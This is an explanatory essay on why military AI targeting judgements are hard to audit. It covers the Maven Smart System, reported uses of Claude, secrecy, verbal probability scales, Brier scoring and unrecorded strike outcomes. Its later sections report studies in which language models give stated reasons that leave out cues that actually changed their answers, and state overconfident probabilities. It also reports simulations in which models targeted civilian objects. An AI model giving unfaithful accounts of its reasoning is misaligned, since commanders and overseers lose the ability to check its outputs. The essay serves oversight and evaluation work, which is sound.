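# Military AI judgements: why they are hard to audit, and how secrecy limits explanation and oversight

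## What military AI systems produce and who has to check it

Armed forces collect far more imagery, intercepted communications and sensor data than their analysts can read, and for about a decade they have used machine learning to sort it. Much of this software is decision support systems, which give a person information, rankings or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand. Current systems learn patterns from data, and some include a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes ordinary prose. Military decision support systems include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the United States' Maven Smart System.

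Some of the decisions that military AI informs are about what to bomb, so it matters whether anyone can check the software's output. The people who use a system often cannot tell how it arrived at an output, and people outside the armed forces who want to examine it are often not allowed to see the records.

### From a drone image to an order

In an invented case whose stages follow US practice, a drone photographs a walled yard at the edge of a town, where a long vehicle stands under netting. A computer-vision model produces a detection, which consists of a box around the vehicle, the label "mobile missile launcher" and a score of 0.83. The score is the model's own measure of how well the image fits the label. Whether it should be read as a probability depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out to be true. The score is well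 calibrated if about 83 of every hundred detections scored near 0.83 turn out to be launchers. A tester can check this by counting, given enough labelled images from similar terrain.

The detection then goes into a database of possible targets. US planners prepare air strikes on a 72-hour cycle, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes stage by stage. Between 60 and 36 hours before the strikes, staff develop targets, nominate them and rank them in a prioritised target list. Unexpected targets can take a faster route, but it has room for only a few. Suppose software proposes the order by combining the detection with intercepted radio traffic and the commander's priorities, and ranks the yard 14th of 212. Nobody can tell from the rank alone how close the yard came to 13th or to 40th, or whether all 212 candidates belong on the list. The rank also depends on weights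 that somebody chose, such as how much a launcher counts relative to a radar, or how fast an old sighting loses its value, so checking the list means checking those weights as well as the data.

Finally, a language model drafts a one-page brief for the commander. Part of it reads, "The vehicle is probably a launcher that arrived overnight, and the compound shows no sign of civilian use." This is a generated judgement, an assessment or recommendation that a language model writes in ordinary prose. The brief replaces the 0.83 with "probably" and omits the rank. The remark about civilian use has no basis in the detection, because the detector looks for vehicles. It might rest on a recent intelligence report, which would be good evidence, or merely on the absence of any report, and the wording doesn't show which.

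People then take over, at least formally. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives a sequence described by the journalist Shashank Joshi. A "weaponeer" matches the target to a munition, a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the air units. All of them could in principle go back to the photograph, but the commander may have seen only the page.

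Public argument tends to group these outputs together as "military AI". Wood and colleagues object to this because a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. Facial recognition can produce false matches and be biased by appearance. A program that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech may instead flag a harmless local expression as suspect. A system that nominates targets raises a further problem, because it lets people hand over the weighty part of the decision. Real systems also mix the types. According to journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, cited by Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines phone records, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score.

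### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone footage by machine learning. Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over and greatly expanded the system. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which relies on Palantir's public demonstrations, describes a platform that takes in more than 150 data sources. Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapons to assign to each target. The article mentions no scores beside the boxes, so we can't tell from it whether a Maven operator sees a score like the 0.83 in the invented case.

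Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed this outline at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He said that Maven fuses the data into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike and generates a course of action, work that had previously taken eight or nine systems (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Officials have also given many figures on scale. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the event where Mazol spoke, Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, an Army corps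 used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. These figures, mostly from officials who want more of the system, measure volume, and an observer cannot use them to work out how many of the targets the software identified correctly.

The role of the language model inside Maven is harder to establish. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September 2026 that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that its users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His remarks amount to official confirmation that Maven's users work with language models, and that these formerly included Anthropic's model, Claude. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a researcher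 at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, described Claude as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent, sitting "on top" of existing programs and with no connection to weapons. Neither Michael nor Kahn described Claude proposing a target.

Reports that the US military uses Claude to identify targets rest largely on anonymous sources. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was supplying real-time targeting and target prioritisation for the Iran campaign. The partial reprint in The News International, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), attributes the statement about targeting to three people, and the statement that most parts of the military used Claude with Maven daily to two. The Decoder, citing the Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance.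 Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites multiple sources who said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a BBC report whose sources said that analysts fed Maven's data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying targets. One of them, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said that officials often used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Similar reports from several newsrooms are stronger evidence than a single report, but readers cannot know whether the reporters spoke to different people. Klare gives the fullest account, in which commanders use the combined system to generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance, but he names no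 source for it.

Defense One disputes this account. It says Claude is an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other components and does not itself recommend targets. One of its reasons is that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model. That is a good argument that Maven can run without Claude, but a weaker one about how planners used Claude, since a person with a chatbot connected to a target database can ask it for the ten most important entries. When an anonymous source says that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, those suggestions could be a vision model's detections just as well as a language model's text. The evidence makes it likely that a language model helped staff find, sort and describe candidate targets, but it does not show which outputs came from which component.

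The date when the Pentagon stopped using Claude is disputed. The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement. The BBC's sources said that the department had still used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael had said in September that about a tenth of the classified work had yet to move, so the accounts conflict only if the late use ran through Maven. The sources imply that it did but do not quite say so.

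### Explanations and the people who need them

Suppose the operator asks why the software identified the vehicle in the yard as a launcher, and the answer is its length and wheel spacing. An explanation like this is a reason that the system or its makers offer for an output, whether or not it is the real cause. The detector may have responded to tyre tracks instead, because the launchers in its training photographs had usually just driven in. In that case the explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not give the actual cause of the output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because people stop asking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation rather than the explanations it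 generates, might reveal that the detector relied on tyre tracks.

Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can learn why a system produced a given output. The definition includes the audience because an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another.

The operator at the screen has perhaps minutes and needs to know what in the image triggered the detection, how old the image is and what the detector tends to mistake for a launcher. The commander needs to know the sources behind the brief, the doubts about them and any contrary evidence, rather than details of the image, because, as Lyngaas writes, commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it. The legal adviser will first ask what facts support the sentence about civilian use, because the law obliges commanders to minimise civilian casualties as far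 as feasible. Scrutiny is this examination of an output by the people who use it, before anyone acts.

Testers need error rates over thousands of images, in the weather and terrain where the unit will fight. A persuasive reason for one detection does not help them. Their work is a form of audit, which is a later or independent check of an output against records, data and outcomes.

Oversight is supervision by a body with authority over the user, such as an inspector general, a legislature or a court. An inspector general needs the sequence of events: which version of the model ran, what the screen showed, and who approved what and when. Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, told CNN that an inquiry into the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output that fed it. A legislator deciding whether to change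 the law or the budget needs to see patterns across many strikes, but first needs to know that AI was involved. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out that members of Congress may not know whether officials used AI tools to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to look into. A judge applies a legal standard to a particular act and needs reasons that a party can contest. Citizens have no authority over the unit and don't need a site's coordinates, but they have a fair claim to know that such systems exist, what rules govern them and what happens when they fail.

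### The double black box

Most of these people face both obstacles at once. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the result a double black box, and summarises the idea in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from the public and largely from Congress, and on which courts mostly defer to the executive. The inner box is the model. Outsiders cannot see what the officials decided or on what basis, and the officials cannot fully see how the software reached its recommendation. Her list of those who have to look in anyway runs from Congress, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general to whistleblowers, allied governments, technology companies and the public. (Patel doubts that the companies will restrain anyone, given how hard they have pushed for military adoption.)

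Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a model's output are separate obstacles to oversight, and removing one leaves the other in place. If the Pentagon gave a congressional committee the photograph of the yard, the logs, the brief and the language model itself, the committee could establish who approved the strike and what they had read. It still couldn't establish why the model wrote that the compound showed no sign of civilian use, because the model is a file of many billions of numbers and no one yet knows how to get a dependable explanation from such a file. If engineers could trace every sentence to its cause but the secrecy remained, the committee would be no better informed than before, because the work would be done on a classified network for people with clearances, and the trace might reveal the intercept or sensor that the secrecy exists to protect.

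The boxes affect each other. Secrecy keeps out most of the researchers who might help open the inner one, and Deeks argues that the difficulty of understanding a recommendation compounds the older difficulty of judging a secret policy. But the boxes are not equally opaque in every case, and the warning from Wood and colleagues applies to the metaphor too. A tester can measure a vehicle detector's errors without understanding how it works, and a ranking may follow a formula that a clerk could read. Israel has defended its targeting software by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. If that description were accurate, the inner box would be close to transparent, and secrecy alone would explain nearly everything outsiders cannot see.

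## Why a judgement in words is hard to score

A tester who can't see inside a model can still compare its outputs with what turned out to be true. For a detector's boxes and scores, this mostly means counting, but sentences are harder to score. Suppose a language model writes that a building at the edge of the town is "likely a command post". To check this later, a tester needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, a probability, a date and a way to establish the outcome, and the phrase doesn't adequately provide any of them.

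A judgement that a building is "likely a command post" is hard to score partly because both terms are vague. "Command post" might mean a brigade headquarters with generators and aerials, or a kitchen where a lieutenant keeps a radio. If troops later find only the radio, one assessor may mark the judgement correct and another may mark it wrong. "Likely" might mean 55% or 80%. The judgement also has no date. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) give the example of a forecast that Bashar al-Assad will likely lose power "soon". If he fell two years later, reasonable people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true, and a deadline of 31 December 2015 would have prevented the argument. They add that judgements about the present, unlike predictions, don't need a date. This works for an airfield but less well for a command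 post, whose staff may leave after the photograph is taken, making the judgement false by the time of the strike. Establishing the outcome also requires someone to enter the building, capture its papers or question the people who worked there, which may be impossible after an air strike.

Some of what a model writes for a commander, such as a recommendation to strike the building before the bridge, is a choice that people can call good or bad but not true or false. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 selected targets. He reasoned that such decisions rarely have a single right answer, so he counted how often the models targeted civilian objects instead of scoring their choices as correct or incorrect. All three models did target civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. This is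 a sensible way to examine a choice of target, but the choice also depends on identifications that are correct or incorrect, such as whether the building held a command post that day.

### Odds in words

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in the early 1950s. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, described it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which became a classic of the profession. The essay begins with a briefing officer who reports a new airfield and calls it "almost certainly" military. The evidence is good but circumstantial: the only aircraft on the field are military, and the support area resembles those of known bases. Kent reckons that this evidence makes the case about 90% of the way, and "almost certainly" is meant to convey the remaining doubt.

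A phrase may not convey the odds its writer has in mind. In March 1951 the board published an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the man, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording. None of them had noticed that they disagreed, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

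Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching words to odds. They began with eleven phrases, decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five. "Probable", or its accepted synonym "likely", meant 75%, give or take 12 points. The table never became compulsory, and other specialists kept their own scales. Photo-interpreters used "probable" for roughly what Kent called "almost certain", so a "probable" launcher and a "probable" invasion carried different odds. Wark surveyed usage at about the same time in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

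US intelligence agencies now have an official scale with seven bands. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates these agencies, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023, and the amended text still includes the seven bands.

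| Directive 203 | Probability | Nearest term in Kent's table | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | No separate band | |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
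| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | No separate band | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

In the invented brief about the walled yard, the detector gave the vehicle a score of 0.83, and the language model wrote "probably a launcher". If the score is well calibrated, Kent's table allows "probably", but an analyst following Directive 203 would have to write "very likely". The commander can't tell from the brief which scale applies, if either does.

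The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence, and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. A writer can be highly confident that an attack is unlikely, or have almost no basis for calling it likely, and a hurried reader can easily confuse likelihood with confidence. NIU, the US National Intelligence University, lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among earlier estimates that contained unexplained statements of confidence.

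It is uncertain how closely analysts follow the scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency's recent guidance still refers them to the directive, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*. But in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. This is one person's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that "likely" in a US document means 55 to 80%. The directive covers intelligence agencies' analytic products and has no provision for text that a model drafts, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a page written inside a targeting tool.

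### Scoring a hundred sites

Once words have numbers, anyone with the outcomes can check their calibration, just as for the detector's 0.83. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly, by averaging the squared distance between probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A claim made at 70% scores 0.09 if true and 0.49 if false. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help.

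Suppose a system labels 100 sites "likely military", and inspectors find that 60 of them are. If the tester reads "likely" as 0.6, each military site adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the total and each of the others adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 24, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. If the tester reads the word as 0.8, the amounts are 0.04 and 0.64, the total is 28 and the score is 0.28. Both readings fit the directive's band, though 0.8 only just. Somebody who knew nothing about the sites and said 50% for every one would score 0.25. So a tester who picks a reading after the fact also decides whether the system did slightly better or slightly worse than that person. Kent's 75% gives 0.26, and the midpoint of the directive's band gives just under 0.25. If nobody assigns the word a number, the judgements can't be scored.

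Even at 0.6, where the calibration is perfect, the label is not much use, because the commander can't tell which 40 sites to leave alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Another system might give 0.9 to 50 of the sites, of which 45 are military, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are. It would be just as well calibrated, and it would score 0.15. The improvement comes from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

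Evaluators can test judgements even when analysts give no numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest checking whether things that analysts called "very likely" happen more often than things they called "likely". This would expose a writer who uses the terms at random, but if 60 out of 100 "likely" things happened, it can't show whether that was a good result. Evaluators can also ask readers what probability a passage implies. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on a study that did this, found that the probabilities readers took from the reports correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so a score built that way partly measures how well the readers forecast.

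The best evidence that armed forces and governments could keep such records comes from Canada. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat put numbers beside their forecasts in internal drafts, but left them out of the finished reports. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had outside experts establish what happened, then scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The mean Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.240, the same as the system that called every site 0.6. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, and Mandel and Barnes's correction would raise a forecast of 75% to 90%.

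That is impressive, but many judgements were left out of the scoring. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16% of those used words such as "could" or "might", which the secretariat thought too vague to convert into numbers. Of the remaining 1,943, about a fifth had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was too loosely worded. Mandel and Barnes checked whether these exclusions had improved the analysts' score. It rose to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial credit, and to 0.097 when they treated the vague wordings as 50%. Both scores are still good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up by the same pair, converted words into numbers and found similar skill and the same underconfidence, though they could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts.

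We can learn little from this about judgements of targets. The 2014 study did not score the quarter of judgements that explained past or current events. "Likely a command post" resembles those judgements more than it resembles a forecast, because it concerns what is in a building now. The Canadian forecasts could also be checked by waiting months for events that newspapers would report. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in 2014 that US intelligence agencies had never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates. The agencies' reviewers graded how well analysts sourced and argued a report, but a well-sourced and well-argued report can still be wrong.

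### Confidence stated by a language model

An evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the number is only more generated text. On this view, the model has learned how people talk about confidence, which doesn't teach it how often they are right. This is a position paper arguing for a different kind of model, but the measurements mostly support its objection.

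*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The main models tested answered between 16% and 29% correctly, where blind guessing would get 10%. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probability each model had internally assigned to the answer it was about to give.

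Other studies also find a gap between the confidence a model calculates and the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, describes models of three to nine billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the model's internal probabilities over possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found both signals inside the network, each as a direction in a many-dimensional space. One direction tracked whether the answer was correct, and was well calibrated. The direction behind the stated confidence was almost unrelated to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common.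 When the researchers steered the stated number to match the internal estimate, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. This looks like the most promising fix, but it requires access to the model's internal state, which chat users don't have.

One likely cause is how developers grade models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues, who showed that tests marked only right or wrong reward guessing over admitting doubt. It also cites Steyvers and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the confidence users take from a model's default explanations persistently differs from the model's internal probabilities.

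Asking for words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but don't calibrate them in the same way. It also found that consistency and calibration are only loosely related. Running the same brief twenty times may therefore fail to expose a poorly calibrated model, since it could write "likely" on every run and be wrong about the odds each time.

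The worst of these figures come from models that did badly on the questions, and a model that answers 90% of them correctly can't be more than ten points overconfident on average. The larger models that Maven's users have tried may therefore look much better on a test like this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites 2023 research which found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than internal probabilities, although those models remained overconfident when asked naively. But an average over easy questions is a poor guide to the hard ones, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found the largest failures where the model was genuinely uncertain, which is when a commander most needs an accurate confidence figure.

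Developers can also correct a model's confidence scores without changing the model, by comparing the scores with known answers and rescaling them. The correction tends to become less accurate when conditions change, and in a war the enemy changes them on purpose, with new camouflage netting or decoys. To keep the correction accurate, someone has to keep supplying known answers from the war itself.

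### Outcomes that nobody records

The earlier example had 100 sites, 60 of them military. This time, no inspector visits every site. Staff strike the sites where the evidence looks strongest, and assess a strike only if a drone is free. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| What happened to the site | Sites | Military | Not military | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck, then assessed | 30 | 27 | 3 | Yes |
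| Struck, never assessed | 20 | 13 | 7 | No |
| Never struck | 50 | 20 | 30 | No |
| All sites | 100 | 60 | 40 | |

The record contains 30 sites, 27 of them military, so the system appears to be right 90% of the time. It is actually right 60% of the time. The record is missing 37 of the system's 40 errors, which could happen without anyone hiding them.

The Brier score also becomes less reliable. On the recorded sites alone, reading "likely" as 0.8 scores 0.10 and reading it as 0.6 scores 0.18, so 0.8 looks more accurate when 0.6 actually is. A careful tester would conclude that the system is underconfident and that its "likely" should be read as 0.9. A commander who believed this might reasonably order strikes further down the list, among the 50 sites not yet struck, of which only 40% are military.

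Selection can also bias the record the other way. If investigators visit only the strikes after which someone reports dead civilians, they will find a far higher error rate than the system's average. Unless outsiders know how cases were chosen for assessment, they can't tell whether the accuracy figure is too high or too low. The system could be right anywhere from 27% of the time, if all 70 unrecorded sites were civilian, to 97%, if all were military. Mandel and Barnes could fill their gaps with cautious guesses because about a fifth of the outcomes were unclear, but with 70% missing, the guesses would determine the result.

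The table also leaves out every launcher the system failed to flag, because only candidate sites have rows. The assessments it relies on may also be wrong. Footage of a collapsed building confirms that the bomb hit it but gives little evidence of who was inside. If the assessor works that out from the same intercepted call that put the building on the list, the check isn't independent, and a strike made because of an error in the call will count as a success.

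Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some estimates can never be checked, but argue that an organisation should measure what it can, as a baseball team measures batting even though fielding is hard to measure. That seems right for most strategic forecasts, but it is less safe for targets, because the judgement being tested helps decide which cases produce an outcome to check it against. A better sample would require choosing sites at random from the whole list, including sites that nobody struck, and reconnoitring them. Commanders would have to give up sensor time during a campaign to look at places they had already decided not to attack.

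### The case for words

Many analysts have resisted numbers, partly to avoid embarrassment but also on principle. One of the "poets", as Kent called his opponents, told him that he was giving language a "bogus precision", and that expressions such as "may well" convey a rough sense of likelihood when the evidence doesn't support specific odds. The poets also pointed out that many readers treat such words as loosely as they do, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

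The former analyst in The Cipher Brief objects on more practical grounds that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts who have to argue over "likely" and "very likely" waste time on a distinction their customers don't need. The analyst thinks four broad bands would be more honest than seven and would be used more often.

This is a good argument for wide bands but a weaker one for having no numbers at all. Kent had accepted much of it when he cut eleven phrases to five. The Canadian secretariat kept its numbers out of the reports that ministers' advisers read, so the advisers couldn't mistake them for science, but evaluators could still use them. A scored record would also show how much precision is false. If claims made at 70% and 80% come true equally often, the analysts can't tell the two levels apart and should stop trying to distinguish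 them.

Defending vague wording as nuance tends to hide the harm it does. Kent thought analysts used "serious possibility" because it sounds definite while freeing them from responsibility. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that analysts who constantly hear about the dangers of overconfidence will hedge everything, leaving decision-makers with less information than the evidence could have given them.

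The poets have a stronger case when they object to what a number leaves out. An analyst may say 50% because two good sources contradict each other, or because there are no sources at all, and a commander should treat those situations differently. Kent used "possible" on its own for matters on which nobody could give odds, and Directive 203 requires analysts to explain where their uncertainty comes from. A number that a language model generates on request is more open than most to the charge of bogus precision, since it may have little connection even with the model's own internal estimate. A number would also hardly help with some sentences, such as the statement in the brief about the yard that the compound "shows no sign of civilian use". Adding "80%" would make it easier to score, but the commander would still need to know how long anyone had watched the compound, and with what sensor.

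## Why a model's stated reasons may not be how it reached its answer

A commander who doubts the sentence about civilian use can ask the language model to explain it and get a reason within seconds. The reason given might be that four days of drone footage show no family cars or laundry. Even if the footage exists and shows this, the model may have produced the sentence because briefs in its training data usually contain one like it.

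Software can estimate which parts of an input affected a model's output, or the model can write reasons before or after it answers. These methods give different kinds of evidence, but none of them is a record of the computation.

### What the detector responded to

For a classifier such as the vehicle detector, the usual explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the score. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, change the input and measure how the score changes. LIME repeatedly hides random patches of the image, then fits a weighted sum that imitates the detector on similar images and uses the weights as the explanation. SHAP divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

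Suppose only the vehicle and the tyre tracks behind it matter in the yard photograph. An analyst covers these two patches with grey in every combination.

| Patches left visible | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vehicle only | 0.30 |
| Tracks only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.83 |

SHAP averages what each patch adds over the possible orders of uncovering them:

$$\phi_{\text{vehicle}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.10)+(0.83-0.50)\big] = 0.265$$

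$$\phi_{\text{tracks}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.50-0.10)+(0.83-0.30)\big] = 0.465$$

The two shares add up to 0.73, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.83. The tracks account for most of it, so the operator was given the wrong reason when told that the detector relied on length and wheel spacing.

A real image has far more patches, and even fifty have about a quadrillion combinations, so the software tries only a sample. The choice of grey is a more serious weakness. The detector was probably never trained on pictures of a truck beside a grey rectangle, so its score for one may mean little. If the analyst covers the tracks with bare sand instead, the vehicle alone might score 0.60. The vehicle's share then becomes 0.415 and the tracks' share 0.315, which reverses the explanation even though the detector hasn't changed. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a philosophical essay on military systems,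 Wood (2026) cites research showing that systems with explanations can be as opaque in practice as systems without them. Wood adds that an explanation users judge wrong may damage their trust more than having none.

Engineers can apply attribution to language models too, but a one-page brief has hundreds of words, and each would have a separate score for each of the thousands of words in the input. No commander could use that many scores, which is one reason people ask for a written explanation instead.

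### Reasons in prose

When someone asks a language model why it wrote a sentence, the model generates text that fits the conversation so far, including that sentence. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the new text describes how the model produced the sentence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that flattery of the user, invention or bias can make them coherent but misleading. It also notes that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy. A unit that turns on explanations after testing may therefore be using a slightly less accurate system than the one it tested.

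A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be the real reason for that answer than an explanation written afterwards. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can influence the answer, though they may not. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for cases where the answer is settled before the chain begins.

One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the effect varied a great deal between tasks. If an inserted mistake makes no difference, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. But a user would often prefer a model that ignores the mistake and gives the right answer,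 even though this counts as unfaithful reasoning.

### Planting a cue

In the standard test of faithfulness, the tester asks the model a question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model's explanation mentions the expert.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes this with two indicators. $I$ is 1 if the change to the prompt changes the decision, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the change. A faithful explanation has $M = I$, so it also fails if it credits a cue that made no difference. Many studies look only at the cases where the cue worked, and report

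$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\#(I=1 \text{ and } M=1)}{\#(I=1)}$$

To test the model's rationale for its judgement about the yard, a tester could add the line "The commander regards this compound as a launch site" to the prompt. If the model's answer changes from "possibly a launcher" to "probably a launcher" but its rationale mentions only wheel spacing, the rationale has left out the commander's view, which changed the answer.

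Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with prompts that suggested an answer, for example through an authority figure or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so an explanation that looks thorough is no safer to rely on than a short one.

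Models differ widely on this measure. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose learned numerical values are public. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of cue, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. Each model answered the plain question only once, so some switches may have happened because answers to hard questions vary between attempts, not because of the cue.

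How often models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the kind of cue. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time. Military staff encounter many cues like the last two, such as a senior officer's known view or yesterday's brief on the same compound.

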